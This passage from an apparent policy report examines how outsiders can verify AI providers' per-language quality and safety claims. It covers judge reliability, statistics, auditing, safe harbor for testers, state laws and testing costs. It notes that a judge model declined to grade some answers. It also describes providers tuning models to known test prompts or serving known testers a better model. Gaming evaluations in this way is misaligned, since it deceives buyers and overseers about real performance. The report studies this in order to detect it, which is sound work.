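Lee and colleagues compared 14 judges with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement. All but one, the Korean model Kanana 2, agreed less with the humans on translated Korean prompts than on the English originals. Claude Opus 4.5, the best judge in English, fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Some judges also refused to grade some answers. In its standard mode, Claude Opus 4.5 graded only 77.4% of the answers, and those it declined to grade may well have included some of the worst. To address these problems, Lee and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges from different companies, one of them Korean.

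Zhang and colleagues report perfect agreement between their judge and two human raters in Swahili, compared with an average of 0.96 in English. But they checked only 30 answers per language, and the human check relied on Google Translate for all languages except Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The Swahili result is therefore weak evidence that the judge understands Swahili as well as a speaker does. When they replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the harmful-answer rate of GPT-4o Mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. That change is bigger than ten of the 13 language gaps that Lee and colleagues found on MultiJail.

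A safety block should name the judge and give its sensitivity and false-alarm rate in the card's language, along with the number of answers that speakers of that language checked. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating judges separately for each language and reporting how often human raters disagreed. If two Hausa-speaking clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is dangerous, the grading rules probably need work before an automated judge applies them.

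### Does publishing weak spots help attackers?

If a developer reported a high harmful-answer rate in Hausa, the clinic would learn of the risk, but people who want harmful answers would also learn which language to use. The danger is greatest for weapons and hacking, where one detailed answer could contribute to serious harm. Test prompts can also be hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they may contain sensitive technical details, that export controls may limit who can see them, and that every translator or translation service that handles them could leak them.

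The Forum recommends publishing methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private. It presents this as a goal for future disclosure standards, so providers have not yet agreed on what to publish. The term "aggregate" is also ambiguous. An average over all languages would protect the provider's reputation but give the clinic no useful information. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum asks for results by language, kind of harm and testing method instead of a single score. The two recommendations are compatible if providers average over test items but report each language and kind of harm separately. Keeping test items private also makes them less likely to end up in training data.

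Keeping the failure rates themselves secret probably protects people less than it seems. Someone determined to misuse a public model can try it in several languages with little effort, and researchers such as Zhang and colleagues already publish comparisons by language. A clinic has less time and expertise to find the same weaknesses. Many everyday harms also involve no attacker. A patient who gets a bad answer about an overdose is herself at risk, and hiding the failure rate would only make it harder for the clinic to protect her.

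Disclosure rules could differ by kind of harm. For self-harm, medical advice and harassment, providers should publish the rate of harmful responses in each language. For weapons and hacking, they could publish only whether the model stays below a stated limit and give the detailed results to government testers. If a model exceeds the limit, the provider could have a fixed period to fix it before publishing the result, much as software companies often get time to fix a security flaw before researchers reveal it. The same rule should apply to every language, because a provider that withheld only its worst results would show attackers which languages are weakest.

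Safety testing also has to cover languages outside the supported list, since attackers can write in any language the model understands. The Forum suggests thorough tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for a larger set and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages, with wider coverage for adversarial testing. A provider that leaves Hausa off its list should still test whether the model gives harmful answers in Hausa, because current models usually answer in unlisted languages.

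## How could outsiders check a provider's language claims?

Providers run most of the tests behind their language claims themselves, so a buyer has to trust the results unless someone else can repeat them. How much an outsider can check depends on the access each claim requires.

| Access needed | What an outsider can check | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The published document | Whether each entry gives a precise language, a date, a model version and a test | Baobab 2.0 passed a 500-question test in Hausa, Latin script |
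| Ordinary use of the model | Language fidelity, accuracy, fluency, token counts and the safety of the finished product | 95% of answers are in Hausa |
| Private access | How the model behaves without its safety classifier, and whether its training data contains test questions | The classifier causes 25 of the 30 refusals |
| None that works well | The language mix of a closed model's training data | 0.2% of the training text is Hausa |

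Reading the document is the easiest check, and it can reveal a lot. Uppadhyay and colleagues scored their 23 releases from documentation alone. When a provider reports a safety evaluation "across 14 languages", Onuoha and colleagues suggest checking whether it states, for each language it makes a claim about, how much test data there was, where the data came from and whether anyone verified it. An entry with all these details can still be wrong, so someone also has to query the model.

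Outsiders can hardly check the language mix of a closed model's training data. The quality of a model's answers in Hausa is poor evidence of how much Hausa it was trained on, because it can carry over abilities from other languages. Even an auditor inside the company would depend on the company's records and on language-identification software that mislabels some languages. A clinic that uses the model in Hausa can do without this figure if it knows how good the answers are.

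### A checking procedure

Suppose that the provider of the invented model Baobab 2.0 claims 95% language fidelity in Hausa. An outsider could check this in seven steps:

1. Before testing, write down the claim, the number of prompts and the result that would contradict the claim.
2. Fix the model snapshot, and record its identifier, the date, the settings and the access route.
3. Have native speakers write fresh prompts for the same tasks, in the same proportions, as in the provider's test.
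4. Run the prompts and save every answer.
5. Score the answers by the provider's rules, and have Hausa speakers check a random sample of them.
6. Compare the result with the card, allowing for chance.
7. Send any disagreement to the provider, give it a fixed time to respond, and then publish all the results, including those that match the card.

To check a provider's language claims, outsiders need to identify exactly which model they are testing. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that only 14% of mentions of major providers' models in research papers specify an exact snapshot. Customers can also access nominally the same model through the provider, a cloud company or a reseller, and these routes may differ in version, default settings or the model they actually serve.

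A fixed identifier does not guarantee a fixed model either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to watch for changes, using the probabilities that some services return for possible next tokens. These vary slightly between runs, so the method compares many of them statistically over time. It can detect as little as one step of further training. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether a hosting company is serving the model it advertises or a different one, such as a compressed version. It needs a trusted copy for comparison, so it suits open-weight models such as Muse Glimmer.

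The third step matters because fidelity can depend heavily on the task. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, GPT-4o Mini wrote in Fongbe in 88% of texts with set constraints but in only 32% of conversations that switched topics. If a provider tested the first task and a checker tested the second, the checker would appear to refute an accurate claim.

Scoring errors can have the same effect. Suppose that 95% of Baobab's answers are in Hausa, but the language identifier recognises only 95% of Hausa text. Even if it never mistakes another language for Hausa, it will report fidelity of about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). GlotLID's mixed record shows that errors of this size are realistic. Using the provider's own identifier makes the two scores comparable, and the speakers' sample shows how far to trust them.

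If the checker uses an LLM judge to grade accuracy or fluency, the judge's scores need a similar correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that high agreement between judge and humans does not prevent false findings. For five-point ratings, most agreement measures showed the greatest risk at 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample graded by people to estimate the judge's errors and correct the full set of scores.

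The method also makes human grading go further. If people grade *n* of *N* answers, and the correlation between their grades and the judge's is *r*, the sample is worth about this many human grades:

*n* ÷ (1 − *r*²(1 − *n* ÷ *N*))

If people grade 200 of 1,000 answers and an LLM judge grades all of them, an *r*² of 0.4 between the judge's grades and the human ones makes the combined estimate about as precise as one from 294 human grades. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if *r*² is below 0.2, which may rule out LLM judges in some low-resource languages.

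### How many answers are enough?

A score of 90% is much stronger evidence against the provider if the checker tested 200 answers rather than 20. The last column below gives the chance of a result at least this bad if the true rate is 95%.

| Correct answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Chance if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% | 26% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% | 0.27% |
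| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% | 55% |

For 18 of 20, the chance is one minus the probabilities of no failures and of exactly one:

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

If the claim is accurate, about a quarter of such tests would therefore still show two or more failures. In a test of 200 answers, 20 or more failures would be strong evidence against the claim, because an accurate claim would lead to that result only about once in 375 tests.

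The table uses Wilson intervals because the simpler formula is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that even with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

A test score that matches the provider's claim is weaker evidence than it appears. If a model answers 190 of 200 questions correctly, it scores 95%, but its true accuracy could still be 91%. The checker should therefore report that the test found no disagreement with the claim, not that it confirmed it.

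The provider's figure may also be an estimate. If it comes from 475 correct answers out of 500, the checker's result has roughly a 0.7% chance of falling this far below it, up from 0.27%. The evidence is still strong, but a checker can calculate this only if the card gives the number of answers.

#### Why the number of prompt writers matters

All these calculations assume independent prompts, but prompts by the same person tend to resemble one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a similar effect with mathematics problems made from templates. A small model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten.

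A standard formula converts related prompts into an equivalent number of independent ones. If each writer contributes *m* prompts, and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one writer's prompts are, then:

equivalent prompts = total prompts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose ten Hausa speakers write 20 prompts each and *ρ* is 0.1. The 200 prompts then provide only as much information as about 69 independent prompts. A score of 90% would be like getting 62 of 69 right, which would happen about 6% of the time if the claim were true. If 40 speakers wrote five prompts each, the 200 prompts would provide as much information as about 143 independent ones.

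The value of 0.1 is invented. In Qiu's data, *ρ* was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but 0.04 for software tasks from the same repository, so a checker would have to estimate *ρ* from a pilot or earlier results. Recruiting more writers is the safer choice, and it also captures more of the ways people phrase a question.

### Checking many languages at once

A checker who tests 100 accurate claims and reports a disagreement whenever the result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the claim were true can expect about five false alarms. The chance of at least one is over 99%, so the checker could easily accuse a provider wrongly.

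The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of claims, so each of the 100 tests must meet a limit of 0.05%. For a claim of 95% tested with 200 answers, the cut-off falls from 184 correct answers to 178. The score of 180, which was strong evidence when the checker tested one language, no longer counts as a disagreement. The correction also makes real problems easier to miss. If the model's true rate were 90%, the correction would reduce the chance of detecting the shortfall from about 86% to about 35%.

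Retesting the languages that fail is often better. The checker could use the cut-off of 184 for every language, write 200 new prompts for each language that fails, and report a disagreement only if that language fails again. With 100 accurate claims, this would produce about 0.2 false alarms on average, and it would still detect about 73% of models with a true rate of 90%. Only the few languages that fail the first test would need extra work.

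Correcting for multiple comparisons can also change conclusions about published scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on the MMLU knowledge test. After a correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were small enough to be due to chance. A provider that claims to lead in dozens of languages should make the same kind of correction.

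### What providers need to release

An outsider can test a claim with new prompts alone, but cannot explain a disagreement without knowing what the provider did. For each score, the provider should release:

- the prompts, or a representative sample if some must stay private
- the settings, including the standing instructions, randomness, reasoning effort, length limit and number of attempts
- the grading rules, including any instructions to an LLM judge
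- the raw outputs, with the grade for each one
- access to the snapshot for a stated period after the provider replaces it

Raw outputs are especially valuable because they can help explain why two scores differ. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to store evaluation results in a common format, compared official results for three models on fourteen tests with new runs, question by question. On one test, the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced actual answers that scored low but above zero. The scores alone would have suggested a small difference in ability, but the likely cause was a fault in how the model was run. The project could not always find the cause of a mismatch, because some records lacked details of how the model had been run.

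Academic papers also often omit such material. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 papers on systems that use language models in several steps and found that 75% lacked controls on randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps.

Old snapshots disappear quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested models between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten of the fifteen it named were no longer available. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice before retiring its Claude 3 models. That is enough time for a prepared team to run 200 prompts, but a community group that first had to raise money and find speakers could easily miss the deadline. Keeping every model available forever would be expensive, but saving the outputs costs very little and would let Hausa speakers regrade them years later.

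The provider also needs a way to handle disagreements. Dhar and colleagues recommend a form for challenging a claim, a named team to respond, and published criteria and deadlines. If the provider confirms a problem, it should correct the card or test again.

### How much do published results disclose?

The EvalEval Coalition's guide *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* reports that only about 3% of published scores come with complete documentation of the test setup, which is needed to repeat the test.

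That figure is out of date, and "complete" was always too strong. It appears to come from the project's June 2026 paper, in which 96.5% of results were missing at least one detail and 3.5% were missing none. But for most tests the paper required only two settings, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the maximum answer length, so a result could count as documented without its prompts or code.

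The project has since changed its rule. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight setup items, such as the test software, its version and the number of attempts. Any of several details can satisfy an item, and items that do not apply to a test no longer count against its result. Under this rule, 78% of 134,652 results leave at least one item undisclosed, according to the coalition's current site, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*.

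The increase from 3.5% to 22% is not evidence that reporting has improved, because both the rule and the set of results changed. The newer figure is the better one to cite, but it still overstates how much outsiders can check. The eight items do not include prompts, grading instructions or raw outputs, all of which outsiders need to check a language claim.

About 92% of the results on the current site come from outside organisations, so the 22% mostly reflects how those organisations report. Developers may do worse. The June paper found 180 combinations of model and test for which both a developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the required settings and the developers supplied none.

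Independent repetition is also rare. In the same paper, 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases. The current site puts the share at 21%. Some disagreements may come from vague model names. On one knowledge test, two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2, which comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models.

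None of these figures is specific to a language. The collection contains a disproportionate number of English tests, and Reuel and colleagues list better coverage of other languages as future work.

### Who should do the checking?

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Usually public models only | Strong in statistics, but not always fluent in the language | Good, unless they rely on the provider for funding or access |
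| Language communities | Public models only | Best at judging language and local context, but may need statistical help | Good, unless members work for the provider |
| Government institutes | Sometimes private access | Strong in safety testing, with uneven language coverage | Independent of the provider, but open to political pressure |
| Paid auditors | Private access by contract | Depends on the staff they hire | At risk if the provider chooses and pays them |

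The best team for the clinic would probably be Hausa-speaking clinicians working with a university statistician. They could test fidelity, accuracy and the finished product's safety without the provider's cooperation. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) argue for involving people with local knowledge in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They point to the community health workers who helped build the Samiksha tests in India, and who knew which terms people use and how long an answer they want. Government institutes cannot always supply that knowledge, and in their joint safety test of ten languages, some languages had few reviewers.

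Institutes and auditors are most useful for checks that require private access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor's report on a model's training languages would therefore depend partly on trust in the company. The proposal covers safety and security, so an audit might examine whether a model gives harmful answers in Hausa but not how fluent its Hausa is.

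A provider that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. As safeguards, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms and requiring waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that could benefit from more auditing, such as the product-testing company UL Solutions, but these safeguards would restrict auditors as well as providers.

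Programmes that give researchers special access have a similar weakness because they let companies select their own evaluators, as Bhatia and colleagues point out. Yet excluding everyone connected to a provider could leave nobody to test some languages, since the few qualified speakers may already have translated or graded text for a provider. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a blanket ban on conflicts of interest impractical for evaluators in general and prefers disclosing and managing them.

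### Legal protection for testers

A fidelity check looks much like ordinary use, but a safety check involves sending harmful requests, which may break the provider's terms of service. The provider could suspend the tester's account partway through or threaten legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" to protect people who test models in good faith. A few months later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that leading companies' terms still prohibited safety research.

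The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* distinguishes two kinds of protection for researchers. A legal safe harbor reduces their risk of liability, and a technical one assures them that the company will not penalise them when it enforces its terms. A team testing a model's responses to self-harm messages in Hausa would need both, because an automated system could close the team's account partway through testing even if the company had promised not to sue.

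In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a standard set of protections for good-faith research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over such research and to exempt it from some restrictions in their terms. The protections cover only systems the organisation owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but does not list any organisation that has adopted the protections. Without a law or wider adoption, testers still have to check each provider's policy.

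Protection for researchers needs limits, because someone seeking dangerous information could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice. For language tests, the conditions could include registering the plan in advance, protecting users' data and reporting serious failures privately before making them public.

### Could providers tune models to the checks?

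Once a provider knows the test prompts, it can train the model to do well on them without improving the model's Hausa more generally. This could happen deliberately, or through the same kind of leak that contaminates public benchmarks. Keeping the prompts secret gives limited protection, because anyone who tests a closed model sends them to a service that the provider or its partners run, and the provider may know them after a single use.

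Checkers should write new prompts for each round of testing and publish them afterwards so that others can examine the work. Using ordinary customer accounts, where the terms allow it, would also make it harder for a provider to give known testers a better model.

Comparing a model's scores on published and new prompts can reveal tuning to the published ones. Suppose Baobab answers 192 of the provider's 200 published prompts correctly and 180 of 200 new ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, but the new prompts might be harder. To test this, the checker could run both sets on several other models, preferably ones released before the provider published its prompts. If those models do equally well on both sets, tuning or leaked prompts become the more likely explanation for Baobab's gap.

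## Who could require language-level disclosure, and what would it cost?

Outsiders can check a language claim far more easily when the provider has published precise results. So far, providers have mostly decided for themselves how much to publish, but governments have begun to influence that decision through a voluntary pledge announced in India and laws in two US states.

### The New Delhi commitments

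On 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These are pledges by AI companies, separate from the declaration that governments adopted at the same summit. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list may be missing one company, because the minister calls twelve company leaders to the stage in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

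The companies pledged to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. They also pledged to strengthen testing of AI systems across languages and cultures. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, they will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages.

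In these accounts, only the pledge on usage includes a promise to publish. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that companies agreed to "analyze and publish" their usage data, while their pledge on language testing was only to strengthen it. The Asia Group reports a deadline for the usage data, the next summit in Geneva in 2027, but none for the testing. A signatory could therefore find serious problems when testing its model in Hausa and keep the pledge without disclosing them.

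Bhatia and colleagues call the language pledge a "clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" to test models in many languages. It is less clear than they suggest, since the minister's announcement included no number of languages, measure of success or oversight. Bhatia and colleagues also want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved since.

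The Asia Group expects signatories to report progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), a voluntary format in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, found that the format's flexibility had encouraged a wide range of organisations to take part but made their reports hard to compare. The OECD was piloting a new version in March 2026, which could easily include a question about which languages a company had tested and with what results.

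Signatories Meta, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI have published very different amounts about languages since the summit. The better documents are hard to attribute to the pledge, because Meta and Anthropic had published language lists or scores before it. Anthropic was already improving its models in ten Indian languages when the summit began, according to The Decoder.

### What California and New York require

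California has gone further than the pledge by requiring a language list for some models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the developer of a "frontier model" must publish a transparency report when it releases the model or a substantially modified version. The report must include "the languages supported by the frontier model" and the model's release date, types of output and intended uses. A developer can put this information in a system card or model card.

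This comes close to the list that Mukherjee and colleagues proposed, since it ties supported languages to a dated release. But the law leaves out most of what would make the list useful to a buyer:

- It does not define "supported", so a developer could list a language merely because the training data included it.
- It does not require quality or safety results for each language. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they need not say which languages they tested.
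- It does not require a record of changes. A new report is due only after a substantial modification, and large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one.
- Its ban on false or misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with those frameworks. An exaggerated claim about Hausa falls outside it.

It is also unclear how specific the list must be. Anthropic's statement that Claude works in most languages that use standard Unicode characters arguably describes supported languages, but it would be useless to the clinic.

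The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million are liable. A smaller developer of a frontier model has the same duty to list languages but faces no fine under this law for failing to do so.

Most small models are exempt because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta's Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, so to reach the threshold Meta would have needed about this many tokens:

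10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴

That is 560 trillion tokens, many times more than developers usually report. California therefore almost certainly doesn't require a language list for the model that has the most detailed one. A clinic that can afford only a small model would get little from the law. The legislature was concerned with weapons, hacking and loss of control. Computing power is a reasonable trigger for rules about those risks, but a poor guide to which models need language documentation.

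New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state amended the act in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required transparency reports as identical to California's. IRMI's summary, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes the same words about supported languages and adds that a new state office can make rules to implement the act. The office might use that power to define "supported", for example by requiring developers to name the script and the test behind each language they list, though a developer could argue that this exceeds what the legislature intended.

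The federal government is unlikely to set a stricter rule soon. Duball reported in September 2026 that the government would keep relying on self-regulation after six companies signed a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

#### Do any rules cover language pairs?

MultiLingual claims that no ISO standard, provision of the EU's AI Act or US regulation requires companies to disclose which language pairs they cover. That is literally correct for the two state laws, since a developer could list Hausa and Fulfulde without saying whether its model can translate between them. But readers could easily conclude that US developers have no duty to disclose languages at all, which is wrong for frontier models in California and soon will be in New York. The article cites no legal texts, so its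 claims about ISO and the EU need checking.

### Consumer law, contracts and repositories

Laws against misleading advertising could cover models that the state laws miss, because they apply to what a company claims rather than to how much computing power it used. They work better when the claim is precise. A regulator could test "answers medical questions in Hausa with 95% accuracy" and ask the company for its evidence. "Supports 100+ languages" is much harder to disprove, since a model that can produce one sentence in each language supports them in some sense. Published language cards would make consumer law easier to enforce, which gives a cautious company a reason not to publish them. Consumer law may not help the clinic much, because in many countries it mainly protects individuals and leaves organisations to rely on their contracts.

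A large buyer can write its requirements into the contract. CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, suggests that India could make it a condition of public contracts, and of funding under the government's IndiaAI programme, that companies adopt self-regulatory frameworks. The same approach could work for language cards. One clinic has little bargaining power, but a Nigerian state health ministry buying for hundreds of clinics could insist on terms like these:

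> The supplier will provide a fixed snapshot of the model for use in Hausa written in Latin script. At least 95% of its answers to the buyer's 500 test questions must be correct and in Hausa. The supplier will give 60 days' notice of any change to the model or its safety classifier. The buyer may then repeat the test and cancel without charge if the model fails.

With a pass mark of 475 out of 500, a model whose true rate is 95% would fail nearly half the time by chance. Lowering the pass mark to 467 would reduce that to about one time in 20, but a slightly worse model could then pass too. The ministry and the supplier would have to agree on who bears the risk of a wrong result.

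Repositories such as Hugging Face could ask developers of open-weight models to mark each language tag "tested" or "untested" and to link to the result for each tested language. Software could check that the link works and that the language code is valid. Repositories could rank tested models higher in searches for a language, which would give developers a reason to provide this information. Removing models with incomplete entries would be too harsh, because many developers are volunteers or students.

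### What would it cost?

The following estimate uses invented assumptions, which readers can replace with their own:

- A provider covers 100 languages and releases four model versions a year.
- Speakers write 1,000 prompts in each language once, half for quality and half for safety, at ten minutes each.
- The provider runs the safety prompts on both the model alone and the finished product, which makes 1,500 answers per language for each release.
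- Two speakers grade every answer, at three minutes each.
- An hour of a speaker's work costs $30, including recruitment and management.

Writing the prompts takes about 167 hours per language and costs $5,000. Grading the answers takes 150 hours per language and costs $4,500 for each release. With four releases, the first year costs $23,000 per language, or $2.3 million for all 100. Generating the 600,000 answers adds only $12,000 if each takes 1,000 tokens at $20 per million tokens.

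A provider could save money by having speakers grade every answer for only one release a year. For the other three, an LLM judge would grade everything and speakers would grade a random 300 of the 1,500 answers to correct the judge's errors. It could save more by sorting the languages into tiers:

- In 20 languages, speakers grade everything for every release.
- In 30 languages, an LLM judge grades everything and speakers grade 300 answers per release.
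- In 50 languages, software measures language fidelity, translation quality and token counts. Once a year, speakers also write 100 risky messages and grade the finished product's replies.

| Plan | Writing prompts | Grading | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers grade everything | $500,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,300,000 |
| Speakers grade one release fully, then samples | $500,000 | $720,000 | $1,220,000 |
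| Three tiers | $275,000 | $483,000 | $758,000 |

The tiers cut the cost by two-thirds but make the results less certain. For a model that scores 95% on the 500 quality prompts, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points if speakers grade all the answers, and about 3.5 points if they grade only 100 and the judge agrees with people moderately well (an *r*² of 0.4). In languages where the judge is too poor to use, the provider would have to pay for more human grading or accept an even wider margin. For the 50 languages in the cheapest tier, the fields for fluency and instruction following would read "not tested".

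The estimate is most sensitive to wages. If the Hausa card needs clinicians at $90 an hour, its first-year cost rises from $23,000 to $69,000. Finding qualified people could be harder than paying them. The most thorough plan needs about 77,000 hours of work, or roughly 40 full-time workers spread over 100 languages.

The estimate also leaves out legal review, software and the cost of replacing prompts that leak into training data. But some of the work wouldn't require new spending, because providers that already test their models in many languages would only have to publish the results.

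### Would providers shorten their lists?

A provider that could be sued or fined over a wrong claim about Hausa might simply remove Hausa from its list. Testing costs give it another reason to do so. If each extra customer brings in $50 of profit a year, the Hausa card would have to attract 460 extra customers to recover the $23,000 within a year. A provider might expect that many for French but not for Hausa, so the languages with the least documentation now could lose the little they have. California's law does little to prevent this, because a developer could list only English while its model still answers in Hausa.

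A shorter list would sometimes be better. If the model is unreliable in Hausa, the clinic is better off knowing that the provider does not support the language. A shorter list does harm when the provider drops a language in which its model works well, or hides a bad result by leaving the language unlisted. Separate labels for languages in which the model failed a test and languages nobody tested would make bad results harder to hide, since a provider with a bad result could not honestly use "not tested".

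Rules on liability could also distinguish honest mistakes from deception. California already exempts developers' statements about catastrophic risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A similar exemption could protect a provider that ran a stated test properly and reported the result, even if a later test contradicted it. The exemption would not cover a provider that claimed to support a language without testing it.

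Outsiders could use usage data to identify language lists that are too short. The companies that signed the New Delhi commitments promised to publish statistics on how people use their systems, although the accounts of the pledge do not mention a breakdown by language. If OpenAI, for example, reported how many messages it receives in each major language, outsiders could see which heavily used languages have no published test results. For very small languages, providers might have to group the figures to protect users' privacy.

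### The burden on small developers

A fixed testing cost takes up a much larger share of a small company's revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for a large developer, would spend less than 0.5% of it on the full $2.3 million programme. A company that earns $5 million and serves 22 Indian languages would pay about $506,000, or 10% of its revenue. The rule would then be most expensive, relative to revenue, for companies that specialise in languages other developers neglect.

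Such a company could cut the cost to about $229,000, still nearly 5% of its revenue, by releasing only two versions a year and having speakers grade every answer for just one of them. Shared test sets would be of limited help, because writing the prompts accounts for only $5,000 of the $23,000 per language. Most of the money goes on grading new answers for each release, so public funding for graders would save small developers more than public funding for test questions. The graders could also work for several developers at once.

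Lawmakers could also exempt small developers from testing but still require them to disclose which languages they haven't tested. Writing "not tested" next to a language costs almost nothing and gives the clinic more information than an unexplained tag. California's legislature took a partly similar approach when it limited fines to large developers and stated that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But an exemption based only on company size would be a mistake in healthcare, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company's model. Healthcare buyers should insist on testing and expect to pay for some of it.

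### Box-ticking

Bhatia and colleagues warn that the New Delhi commitments could become "a mere box-checking exercise", and the same could happen to language cards. A provider could translate an American health test into Hausa, report a high score and satisfy a rule that requires only a result. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in the West, so a translated Western test might not cover it.

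More detailed rules would only partly solve the problem. If a regulator prescribed one test for every language, scores would be comparable, but providers would concentrate on that test. Letting each provider choose its own test could make the cards as hard to compare as the Hiroshima reports. A reasonable compromise would be to require a small set of common measures, such as language fidelity and harmful-answer rates, plus at least one test designed with local users for each important use.

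Cards should also describe what the provider did about bad results. If Hausa text output fell from 96% to 89%, the next card could report whether the provider had fixed the classifier, restricted the model's use or done nothing. Bhatia and colleagues ask for this kind of feedback to the communities that help with testing, and note that technology companies tend to consult outside experts only sporadically and late. If the cards for three successive releases reported the same failure, readers could at least see that the provider had neglected it.

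### Paperwork or data?

Speakers of a poorly served language might reasonably ask why a company should spend $23,000 measuring how bad its model is instead of improving it. On the assumptions above, that sum would pay speakers to write about 4,600 training examples. Bhatia and colleagues call for more training data as well as testing, and suggest that developers consider smaller models for families of related languages.

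The communities would be right about a language in which models can barely form a sentence, because a quick test can show that the model is unusable and a detailed card would add little. The case for testing is much stronger once people begin to rely on a model. Hausa speakers who have contributed thousands of examples need to know whether the model improved, and the clinic needs to know whether it is safe to use now. Abolishing the card also would not guarantee money for data, since a provider could keep the savings.

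The two kinds of spending can also support each other. When speakers grade answers, their corrections can become training examples, as long as the developer keeps the test prompts out of the training data. Communities would have more reason to take part if they were paid for both kinds of work and could decide who else may use the results. They should also have a say in how to divide a limited budget, because a group that wants its language in schools may need data first, while a group whose clinics already use a chatbot may need safety tests first.
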